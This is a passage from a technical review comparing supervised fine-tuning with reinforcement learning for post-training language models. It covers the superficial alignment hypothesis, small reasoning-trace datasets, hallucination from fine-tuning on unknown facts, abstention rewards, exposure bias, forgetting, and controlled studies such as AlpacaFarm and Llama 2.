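### Making the hypothesis testable

The hypothesis is also hard to refute as long as "knowledge" and "capabilities" have no exact meaning. If a model improves after 10,000 examples, defenders can say that training merely brought out an ability the model already had.

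*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to separate the superficial part of alignment from the rest. It defined the superficial part as whatever a base model can gain from changes to only its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token. These changes were enough to make answers safe and non-toxic, but the model still fell short of the fully tuned one in mathematics and truthfulness.

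Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that nothing restricts superficial knowledge to the last layer. They define superficiality by the amount of information needed to adapt a model. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, this is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target with the model's help:

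$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}.$$

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a set of weight changes. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model lets short programs perform many tasks that would otherwise need long ones.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any working program gives an upper limit. A 4,358-bit program, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter base model Olmo 3 from below 30% to 72.2% on GSM8K. For instruction following with checkable constraints, all three base models reached their best scores with programs of little more than a megabyte. Both sizes are tiny compared with the terabytes of pretraining data, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues count them as support for the hypothesis. They set no cutoff for how short a program must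 be or how high it must score to confirm it, so their results show how scores vary with program length but don't settle whether the hypothesis is true.

Even if the hypothesis is true in this sense, we can't infer from it whether to use SFT or RL, because the definition measures the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. An excellent assistant might differ from a base model by only a few kilobytes of changes, and a developer might still need a long RL run to find them.

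### A few hundred reasoning traces

In early 2025, two teams got large gains in mathematical reasoning from about a thousand demonstrations, each a long reasoning trace in which a model works through a problem, checks its work and corrects mistakes before it answers. Mathematical reasoning had looked like the hardest case for the hypothesis, because Raghavendra and colleagues had found that it kept improving with more data.

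For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking and selected 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. Training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop too early made it continue and raised the score to 56.7%. Only 53.6% of the training traces reached the right answer, which suggests that the model mainly learned a way of working through problems. Muennighoff and colleagues think that the model could already reason and that fine-tuning activated this ability, much as the LIMA team had argued for conversation.

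In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) raised the same model's score, by their measurement, from 16.5% to 63.3% with 800 examples. (The paper's first version gives 57.1% with 817 examples, and both figures are still cited.) They searched tens of millions of problems for those that a strong reasoning model solved only one to three times in 32 attempts. They then ranked the solutions with a simple formula that favored length and words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore". Training on 100,000 uncurated solutions instead lowered the model's score to 6.5%.

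Neither experiment shows that a thousand examples are as good as many more. The *s1* team found little benefit from training on all 59,000 examples, but the test had only 30 problems, so the confidence interval for the difference was wide, from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 20. *LIMO*'s score kept rising with 2,000 examples, to 69.6%. A model of the same size that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples scored 72.6%.

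The small demonstration counts also exclude earlier training. Both teams started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. Some of the *LIMO* solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with RL, so part of the result is due to the teacher's RL, as with Alpaca.

### Small models gain less from few examples

*LIMO* also shows how much this kind of training depends on the base model. After fine-tuning on the same 800 examples, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 2.5% on AIME 2024, and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 68.3%. The gap was narrower on easier problems. Size was not the only factor, because Qwen1.5, an older 32-billion-parameter model with less mathematics in its pretraining, reached only 9.2%.

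*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reported that fine-tuning on as few as 29 DeepSeek-R1 traces recovered much of the reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct, but the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse. The smaller models did learn what such reasoning looks like, since they became better at predicting held-out traces.

The larger model's advantage probably comes from what it learned in pretraining rather than from having more weights to adjust during fine-tuning. To test this, the researchers trained a rank-1 LoRA, a small add-on to the model's weights with 0.03% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning. The 32-billion-parameter model still improved substantially.

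More demonstrations don't immediately solve the problem. *Through the Valley* (2025) reports that small models often got substantially worse after training on 8,000 to 16,000 long traces. Some get stuck repeating themselves. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) found that repetition caused over 60% of the wrong answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on long DeepSeek-R1 traces. But more data may reverse the decline. In *The Valley of Code Reasoning* (2025), He, Shafique and colleagues trained two small models on growing amounts of competitive programming data, and performance fell at first and then rose steadily. A small model may therefore need many more demonstrations, or shorter ones, to learn what a large model can learn from a few.

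SFT on a small set of reasoning traces thus works only above a certain model size, as FLAN's SFT did. That size depends on the task, the traces and the quality of pretraining. When RL fails on a small model, that is evidence for demonstrations only if SFT succeeds on the same base model and task.

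## Why imitation might not suffice: the arguments and their tests, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023, a month before LIMA appeared, two researchers argued that copying a correct, well-written answer can still teach a model the wrong lesson if the model doesn't know the facts in it, and that better demonstrations can't fix this. Other arguments for RL concerned learning from mistakes, generalisation, forgetting, and the difficulty of writing answers compared with judging them. Researchers have since tested most of these arguments, and several turned out to support something narrower than RL.

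### Copying answers the model does not know

John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who invented PPO, made the argument in a lecture on 19 April, according to Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. In one of his examples, reported by The Decoder, the fine-tuning data include a question asking for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo". Training on this example teaches a model that saw the fact in pretraining to state what it has learned, but it teaches a model that never saw it to produce an answer anyway. The people who write demonstrations can't tell which will happen, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. Schulman expected distillation to have the same problem, so that a small model trained to copy ChatGPT's answers, as in the Alpaca recipe, would learn to make things up more often.

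The language researcher Yoav Goldberg set out the reasoning in more detail in a note the same month. Goldberg (2023) explains that when a model is trained on a fact it lacks, it may memorise that one answer, which is harmless but of little use, or it may learn a general habit of inventing answers. The argument covers only questions that a model must answer from memory, not tasks such as summarising a supplied text or writing a story. Goldberg also counts any training that uses an external score as RL, so the argument supports feedback in the broad sense, not PPO in particular.

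A small example shows what a score can add. Give a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −2 for a wrong answer. If its answer is right with probability $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - 2(1 - p) = 3p - 2,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 2/3. A model that is 90% sure should answer, for an expected 0.7 points. At 60% it would lose 0.2 points on average, and at 20% it would lose 1.4, so it should abstain. With a penalty of $c$ for errors, the threshold is $c/(1+c)$. If errors cost nothing, the threshold is zero and even a wild guess is worth making. SFT on correct answers is close to this last case, since the demonstrations never show anyone abstaining. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blames post-training that treats "I don't know" as no better than an error, and proposes scores of the same form as those in the example.

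Such a reward only works if the model can estimate roughly how likely it is to be right. In a 2022 interview with the podcast TalkRL, Schulman said he thought it usually can, because pretraining rewards accurate probabilities. When a model gives a next token 80% probability, that token is correct about 80% of the time. The model must also say "I don't know" occasionally, or RL has no such answers to reinforce. Schulman and Goldberg therefore both wanted some SFT first, to teach the model how to express doubt, and then RL to teach it when to do so.

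Ordinary RLHF doesn't provide this reward. The Decoder reports that Schulman acknowledged that a reward model trained on rankings predicts which answer people prefer but not how much better it is. He also acknowledged that people tend to approve of whatever sounds right. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores depends on how consistently labellers prefer one answer, which may be only weakly related to how much harm the other would cause.

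### What new facts do to a model

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested how fine-tuning on unknown facts affects Google's PaLM 2-S base model. They first asked the model short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. A fact counted as unknown if none of these answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

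The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and the more of them it learned, the worse it did on other questions. If $k$ and $u$ are the learned known and learned unknown examples, each as a share of the whole dataset, test accuracy in percent was roughly

$$36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u.$$

The model also became worse at recalling facts it had known well. After training to convergence on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered 55.8% of the questions it had reliably got right before, compared with 98.4% after the same amount of training on well-known facts.

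Stopping training early can avoid much of this harm. Gekhman and colleagues found the best accuracy after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. The damage came with longer training, up to 50 passes. Most SFT is shorter than that, though OpenAI trained the SFT model it compared with InstructGPT for 16 passes.

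These results fit Schulman's prediction, but the model might have lost some of the facts it knew rather than learned a habit of guessing. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, separated these explanations by teaching models invented places and the countries they belong to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The models knew neither kind beforehand, so if copying unknown answers simply taught them to guess, both kinds should have done equal damage.

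After the model was trained on a million invented places with realistic names, its accuracy on real facts it had known fell by 39 percentage points from its peak. With random identifiers instead of realistic names, the drop never exceeded 4 points, even at the same scale, which also counts against the idea that the model was running out of capacity. A further test with 10,000 places mixed the two kinds of name in different proportions. The closer the model's internal representation of the new names was to that of real cities, the more it forgot, with losses of 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece apparently makes the model more likely to answer "Greece" for similar names, including Milan.

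Interference between similar facts therefore explains the errors that Gekhman and colleagues measured better than guessing does. But those errors were about things the model had known before. Schulman and Goldberg were mainly concerned with whether a model admits it when it has never known the answer to a question, and neither experiment measured that.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

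Developers can find out what a model knows by asking it, which weakens Goldberg's claim that supervised learning can't solve the problem. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every training question once and checked its answers against the correct ones. They added "I am sure" to the demonstrations for questions it had answered correctly and "I am unsure" to the rest, then fine-tuned the model on these demonstrations with the ordinary SFT loss.

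This generally made the model's confidence a better guide to its accuracy. On a measure that rewards ranking right answers above wrong ones, LLaMA 13B scored 68.9 on familiar MMLU subjects, compared with 51.9 after ordinary SFT. The behavior also carried over to a dataset the models had not trained on. But R-Tuning is SFT only in the narrow sense, because it gets its labels by scoring the model's own answers. By Goldberg's definition, it is already close to RL.

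*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) found that supervised refusal training makes models refuse questions they can answer. One cause is that two questions the model represents almost identically can have different training targets, an answer for one and "I don't know" for the other. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that refusal generalizes poorly between types of error. In two training set-ups, models refused only 28% and 33% of the questions that provoked one type of error. The traces of that type in the model's internal state differ from subject to subject.

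Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared supervised training for refusal directly with RL. Their main RL method gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when confidence is above 50%. They also tried a binary reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for either an error or abstaining. Their version of R-Tuning, the supervised method, trained the model to answer "I don't know" to every question it had got wrong in all of 256 attempts. The table shows averages over four question-answering benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without access to outside documents.

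| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| RL, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| RL, with abstaining scored 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

As Schulman feared, the model trained with SFT on correct answers stopped abstaining altogether, and it was wrong three times out of four. The last row is good evidence for the other half of the argument, that RL can teach a model when to express doubt. That model abstained about as often as the R-Tuning model, but it was right on 60% of the questions it answered, compared with 37% for the R-Tuning model.

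The comparison is somewhat unfair to R-Tuning, which taught the model to abstain only on questions it had never answered correctly. The RL reward favoured abstaining whenever an answer was more likely to be wrong than right. A supervised version with the same 50% threshold might have closed part of the gap.

The model trained with RL on a right-or-wrong reward made more errors than the untrained model and never abstained. This reward gives −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions. The RL algorithm, GRPO, scores each answer relative to other samples for the same question. If some samples are wrong and the rest abstain, they all score the same, so training doesn't favor abstaining. If one sample is right, training discourages abstentions along with errors. Whether RL makes a model more honest about its knowledge therefore depends on whether the reward favors abstaining over answering wrongly.

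Even a model that has learned to abstain may do so only when the prompt tells it to. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

### Learning from wrong answers

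The second argument in Goldberg's note applies to all kinds of tasks. Demonstrations show only good answers, so a careless teacher can mislead a student by leaving out an important example. If every demonstration is three paragraphs long, for instance, the demonstrations don't show whether length matters, but scoring a one-line answer from the model would. In formal learning theory, a learner that can test its own guesses is much more powerful than one that only sees examples, and even a hostile teacher can't fool it as long as the teacher's replies are truthful.

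SFT also makes other answers less likely, as in the moon-landing example, but it does so to good and bad ones alike. Labelling all of the model's own answers as bad doesn't help either. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, examine a method called SPIN, which treats each demonstration as the better answer and a fresh sample from the model as the worse one. They prove that a simple (linear) version has the same expected update as ordinary SFT. The extra term is the average gradient over the model's own samples, and this is always zero:

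$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Wrong answers become useful only when something tells them apart from right ones.

Learning the difference doesn't require RL in the narrow sense, since a model can learn it from a fixed set of comparisons using DPO. So the argument favours comparisons over plain demonstrations, but it doesn't show that a model must learn from its own answers.

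### Errors that lead to more errors

In SFT, a model predicts each token of a demonstration after seeing the correct text up to that point. When the model is used, it must continue its own text, including any mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. The concern comes from imitation learning in robotics, where a self-driving car that drifts slightly off course reaches positions no human driver demonstrated, steers worse there and drifts further.

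The size of the problem depends on whether the learner can recover. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of error at each token and writes 1,000 tokens. If it recovers immediately, it produces one bad token on average. If one error spoils everything after it, the expected number of bad tokens is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{1000} \big(1 - 0.999^t\big) \approx 368.$$

For a small error rate $\epsilon$ and length $T$, the two totals are about $\epsilon T$ and $\epsilon T^2/2$. In robotics, the standard remedy is to let the learner act and have an expert label the situations it gets into, which makes the total proportional to $T$ again. RL also trains a model on situations that its own actions create.

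It is unclear how far this applies to language, because a small slip in an essay rarely ruins the rest and models can sometimes correct themselves. Swamy and colleagues also doubt the usual explanation, because a language model can only add text, whereas a driver can steer back onto the road. They don't see how practice on its own mistakes would teach a model to recover unless it can backtrack.

Reasoning models can recover from mistakes, since they can write "wait" and start a step again. SFT can teach this too. The *s1* and *LIMO* demonstrations included checks and corrections, which trained the student models to continue after a mistake, although the mistake was another model's. The endless repetition of small models trained on long traces looks like exposure bias, but researchers disagree about its cause, which could instead be longer or harder demonstrations.

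### Why a reward model should help at all

Human labellers don't always find it easier to judge an answer than to write one, although people often defend RLHF on the grounds that judging is easier. In the TalkRL interview, Schulman described comparisons of long answers that could take half an hour each and yielded a single bit of usable information. Labellers also tended to prefer longer answers unless their instructions warned against it.

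Once people have made their comparisons, a developer can train the policy on them directly, as DPO does, or first train a reward model and then optimise the policy against it. Swamy and colleagues ask why the second method usually works better, even though it adds no human information. The reward model can only lose some of what the comparisons contain, and that same model scores the policy's new samples.

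In an idealised setting, the two routes even give the same result. Let the reward of an answer be the log-probability that some policy assigns to it, and choose the policy $\hat\pi$ whose rewards best fit the comparisons. Now run RL on this reward, $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$, with a bonus for variety in place of the KL penalty. The optimum is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\hat r(x, y)\big) = \hat\pi(y \mid x),$$

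which is the policy that direct training had already found. This holds when the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences and the optimisation is perfect.

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released. They compared offline and online training, which both started from the same SFT model and used DPO with the same settings. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst.

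GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the online models to the offline ones. When training started from the SFT model, the online models' win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and this gap stayed about the same with less of the data. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels. The advantage appeared across the model sizes tested, so this benefit of on-policy training doesn't require tens of billions of parameters.

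The researchers then ruled out several explanations as full accounts of the gap. Running offline DPO for twice as long didn't close it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimisation easier. The advantage also remained when all the comparisons came from the SFT model's own summaries.

They favour the explanation that a rule for judging answers can be simpler than a rule for writing them. They compare this to a maze, where checking a route only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, but finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A network can learn the simpler rule from fewer examples. RL then has to consider only policies that do well under some simple rule, whereas direct training searches among all policies. Consistent with this, reward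 models much smaller than the policy were about as good at picking the best of several summaries as reward models of the same size as the policy.

If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, and online training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. In the second, the score was ROUGE overlap with a particular human summary, so a perfect judge would need to know that summary and could write it out. Online training brought no improvement here.

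The two-word test is weaker evidence than it looks, because exposure bias would produce the same result. A model that writes only two words has almost no chance to build on its own mistakes. The ROUGE test used summaries of normal length, so it distinguishes the two explanations. But a reward model that can't predict the reference summary will also be inaccurate, and no method gains much from an inaccurate reward.

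This experiment compares two ways of learning from preferences. Both used information about bad answers that SFT on demonstrations would lack, so the 10 to 12 points don't measure RL's advantage over SFT. Swamy and colleagues think the same reasoning extends to demonstrations, from which one can also learn a reward, but their experiments don't test this.

### Generalising to new tasks

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT with RLHF on summarisation and instruction following. The RLHF models performed better on inputs unlike their training data, but their answers to any one prompt were much less varied. This lack of variety is a drawback for creative work and for methods that draw many samples and keep the best.

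Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) drew a sharper contrast in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. One of their tasks was a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, as the prompt explained. RL improved performance under the new rule, while SFT made it worse than before training. But the RL runs needed some SFT first, because the base model didn't produce answers in a form that a program could score.

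The SFT models may have failed because of their data. If the rule never changes during training, a model can ignore it and still match every demonstration. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) varied the instructions in the training prompts and found that SFT then adapted well to new rules. When the demonstrations also included worked reasoning, SFT could match RL on harder versions of the tasks. T0 had already suggested that varied prompts matter. The reweighted loss of Wu, Zhou and colleagues, which stops unlikely tokens from dominating SFT, also suggests that learning from demonstrations doesn't inherently generalise poorly. The conclusion that "SFT memorises" is therefore too broad, though it is a fair warning about narrow data.

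### Forgetting less

Fine-tuning a model on a new task can damage its old abilities, and RL seems to do less damage than SFT. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that among models that had learned a new task about equally well, those trained with RL had kept more of their earlier skills. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. There are usually many ways to do a task well, and RL tends to find one close to what the model already does because it samples from the current model and reinforces what works. SFT moves the model toward the demonstrations, even when they come from a distribution far from the model's own.

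If distance is what matters, SFT should also forget less when something keeps it close to the original model. Kaplan and colleagues tried this in their experiments on factual knowledge. They first trained the model briefly on facts it already knew, to teach it the question format, and froze a copy, $\pi_0$. They then continued SFT on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for predictions that differed from the copy's:

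$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big).$$

After ordinary SFT, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 lost about 15 points of accuracy on facts it had already learned. With the penalty, which the researchers call self-distillation, it lost about 2 points and still learned nearly as many new facts. Limiting changes to the model's weights instead of its predictions worked much less well. Training only the attention layers was also successful. The model then learned to answer in the right format but picked up almost none of the new facts, which is useful when the demonstrations are meant to teach behaviour.

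The penalty also helped with real instruction data. After SFT on 15,000 Alpaca examples, accuracy on held-out facts was 7.4 points below its peak without the penalty and 1.7 points below with it. The penalised model also followed instructions slightly better, with a preference rate of 52.3% against 50.5% on AlpacaEval, a test that uses a language model as judge.

This probably doesn't conflict with the InstructGPT team's finding that a stronger KL penalty didn't prevent benchmark losses. Kaplan and colleagues tested facts similar to those in the training data, whereas OpenAI's benchmarks included reading comprehension and translation, which were less like its RL prompts.

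A model can also learn from its own text without a reward. Kaplan and colleagues describe a 2026 method, SDFT, in which the model writes answers and a copy of it with an expert demonstration in its prompt acts as the teacher. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions on the student's own answers. Because this data is on-policy, it gives the student some protection against exposure bias and forgetting. But the method doesn't score the answers, so the student can learn only what the demonstration enables the teacher to do.

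## Controlled comparisons on the same base model, 2023 to 2024

To measure what RL adds to SFT, researchers need two models with the same base and the same demonstrations, only one of which is then trained with RL. OpenAI had made roughly this comparison for InstructGPT, but with its own models and its customers' prompts, which outsiders could not use. The Stanford group behind Alpaca then made it with an open model in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023). SFT accounted for most of the improvement over the base model, and PPO added a smaller but clear gain.

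### Alpaca with and without PPO

The team split up Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, whose answers text-davinci-003 had written. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 of the instructions with their answers. For another 10,000 instructions, the SFT model wrote pairs of answers and crowdworkers picked the better one, at a total cost of $3,000. The team trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used PPO to train the SFT model against it on 20,000 further instructions without answers. For the final test, crowdworkers compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003 on 805 prompts from five public collections.

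Dubois and colleagues also ran the whole process with simulated judges, a pool of 13 differently prompted OpenAI models. The simulated judges agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%).

| Win rate against text-davinci-003 | Human feedback and judges | Simulated feedback and judges |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, no fine-tuning | 6.5% | 11.3% |
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3% | 36.7% |
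| SFT on all 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| Further SFT on the preferred answer of each pair | 37.9% | 36.6% |
| Expert iteration, one round | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| Best-of-n sampling | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| DPO | – | 46.8% |
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |

The standard error is about 1.7 points for each fine-tuned model, so PPO's lead of 10.8 points over SFT with human judges is very unlikely to be due to chance. In log-odds, PPO accounted for about 15% of the total improvement over the base model with human judges and 22% with simulated ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both sets of win rates imply that the PPO model would beat the SFT model 60% to 61% of the time in a direct comparison. That is close to the lower estimate for InstructGPT, 58% to 60%, and well below OpenAI's own figure of 73%.

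Adding demonstrations did not have the same effect as RL. The model trained on all 52,000 demonstrations had seen answers to every instruction used in the experiment, but people liked it no better than the model trained on 10,000. The PPO model's 55% win rate is also higher than the 50% that a perfect imitator of text-davinci-003 would get.

AlpacaFarm, which used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, is further evidence that RL can make a model's answers more popular below roughly 10 billion parameters, the size at which RLHF stopped lowering benchmark accuracy in Anthropic's experiments. The two results are compatible because AlpacaFarm measured preferences, not benchmark accuracy.

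It is less certain that PPO made the answers better, because it also made them much longer. The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters, and the PPO model's averaged between 624 and 683 after 40 to 80 training steps. In the team's data, people preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time, a preference about as large as PPO's whole implied advantage over SFT. Length can't be the only factor, since the model trained on 52,000 demonstrations wrote longer answers than the one trained on 10,000 and did slightly worse. Still, Dubois and colleagues say it is unclear whether their trained models improved in knowledge or faithfulness. When asked who made Berlin, the SFT model answered "the German people", while the PPO model wrote a paragraph of history that wrongly described Otto von Bismarck as a mayor who expanded the city.

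Length also explains why ChatGPT won only 52.9% of its comparisons, less than the PPO model. The team had asked ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters to fit in the simulated judges' prompts. Without this limit, ChatGPT won 89% on AlpacaEval, which uses a slightly different simulated judge, while the PPO model won 44%.

### Copying the best answers

In human evaluations, best-of-n sampling came second to PPO, without any further training of the policy. The paper gives n as 1,024 in one place and 16 in another, and reports that about 16 worked best. The reward model could therefore select good answers from the SFT model's own samples. The difficulty was training the policy to produce them at the first attempt. Expert iteration fine-tuned the SFT model on answers selected this way, but its win rate was only 1.4 points above the SFT model's and five points below that of best-of-n.

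Fine-tuning on a model's own best answers was therefore no substitute for PPO here, though the team's main experiments used just one round of expert iteration. It was also slower, since generating the samples took about four hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, whereas PPO reached its best performance in under two.

Fine-tuning on the preferred answer of each pair performed worst of the methods tested with human feedback. Dubois and colleagues call it "binary FeedME" after OpenAI's method, but OpenAI kept only answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. The better of two answers from a mediocre model may still be mediocre, so the result is only weak evidence about text-davinci-002.

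### Why Meta turned to comparisons

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of open models with up to 70 billion parameters, describes how the team changed its mind about RL. At the start of the project, "many among us expressed a preference for supervised annotation", because a written answer gives a model more to learn from than a choice between two answers. RL had a reputation for instability and seemed to many language researchers "a somewhat shadowy field". By the end, the team considered RL highly effective, particularly for the time and money it took.

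Meta replaced millions of demonstrations from outside datasets with a smaller number of carefully written ones, and results improved notably. The researchers then compared 180 of the human-written answers with samples from the model fine-tuned on them, and found that the model's answers were often just as good. Partly for this reason, they stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and put more of the annotation effort into comparisons, eventually collecting 1,418,091.

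The paper gives two explanations for why comparisons worked better. The first is that annotators vary widely in how well they write, and SFT teaches a model to reproduce that variety, including the worst answers. Annotators are probably more consistent when they compare answers, so the reward model quickly learns to give bad ones low scores. The second is that SFT limits a model to the ability of the best writers, whereas people can recognise an answer better than any they could have written.

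Meta's reward models fit the first explanation well. The helpfulness model agreed with annotators on only 63.2% of helpfulness comparisons overall, but on 80.7% of those where annotators judged one answer significantly better. Such a model is fairly good at filtering out bad answers but poor at judging small differences in quality.

Meta trained five successive RLHF versions, collecting fresh comparisons on the latest models' answers each week. The paper charts the gains per round without listing them, but its text gives some milestones:

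- After the third version, Meta's own reward models preferred Llama 2-Chat to ChatGPT more than half the time, on both helpfulness and safety.
- With GPT-4 as the judge, the last version won more than 60% of the time.
- Human raters, on about 4,000 prompts, preferred the 70-billion-parameter model to ChatGPT 36% of the time and called 31.5% of comparisons ties, which leaves 32.5% for ChatGPT.

The human result is much closer to even than GPT-4's, and the prompts included no coding or reasoning. The third version got worse at writing rhymes, and the team fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

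Meta used only rejection sampling up to the fourth version of Llama 2-Chat, so the model passed ChatGPT on Meta's own measure before any PPO. Much of Llama 2's "RLHF" was therefore SFT on the model's own best answers, not RL in the narrow sense. Repeated rounds of rejection sampling with a large reward model and new comparisons may succeed where AlpacaFarm's single round of expert iteration mostly failed.

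The paper does not report what Meta could have achieved by spending the same money on demonstrations, so the team based its verdict on cost on experience, not a controlled test. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a newsletter post about the release, estimated that the comparisons cost around $25 million at market rates, or about $18 each. The Llama 2 results also provide little evidence about the effect of model size, because Meta ran rejection sampling only on the 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the smaller ones on its answers.

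### When a stronger teacher is available

In 2023, developers of many open models fine-tuned them on ChatGPT conversations, whose answers came from GPT-3.5, and then ran RL or DPO on comparisons judged by GPT-4, a stronger model. The second stage brought large gains. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked whether the gains came from learning through feedback or simply from using a stronger model.

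The researchers took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, the collection of shared conversations that Vicuna had used, and trained several base models on them. The standard recipe was SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the other 90%, with GPT-4 choosing between answers. For all but one base model, this raised the AlpacaEval win rate substantially above that of SFT on GPT-3.5's answers alone, in some cases by more than 10 points. When the researchers dropped the feedback stage and had GPT-4 write the demonstrations instead, SFT alone matched or beat the standard recipe for every base model.

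When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. Results were similar with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4. The test setup favored feedback, because the same model judged both the training comparisons and the final answers, using the same prompt.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible cause with a toy problem of 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. SFT on the teacher's answers moves the student close to the 80th percentile. Feedback on the student's own answers also improves it, but its samples include almost no excellent answers to reinforce, so it ends up well below the teacher.

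Both recipes depend on access to a better model, which a company training the best model in the world doesn't have. If the student already writes as well as its teachers, as Meta found, it gains little from copying them, but feedback can still favour its best answers over its average ones. Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying their result to human feedback. People paid to write thousands of answers may not write the long, detailed ones they prefer to read, and a reward model can capture that preference. The study is therefore strong evidence against RL for a small laboratory that can copy GPT-4, but weak evidence against it for OpenAI.

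LLaMA 7B gained little from feedback, while Mistral 7B gained a lot. In a further experiment, the team swapped the two models' comparison data to test whether LLaMA's poor sample answers were to blame. Mistral reached a win rate of 68.5% when it learned from comparisons of LLaMA's answers and 71.1% with its own. LLaMA reached 47.6% with Mistral's data and 45.0% with its own. The two models are the same size but differed by more than 20 points on either dataset, so parameter count alone poorly predicts how well a model will do after training on feedback.

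### DPO without a reward model or sampling

Sharma and colleagues used DPO because it is simpler and cheaper than PPO. The loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived is the Bradley-Terry loss with the policy's log-probabilities, measured against the reference model's, in place of a reward:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \log\big(1 + e^{\,s_\theta(y_l) - s_\theta(y_w)}\big), \qquad s_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big),$$

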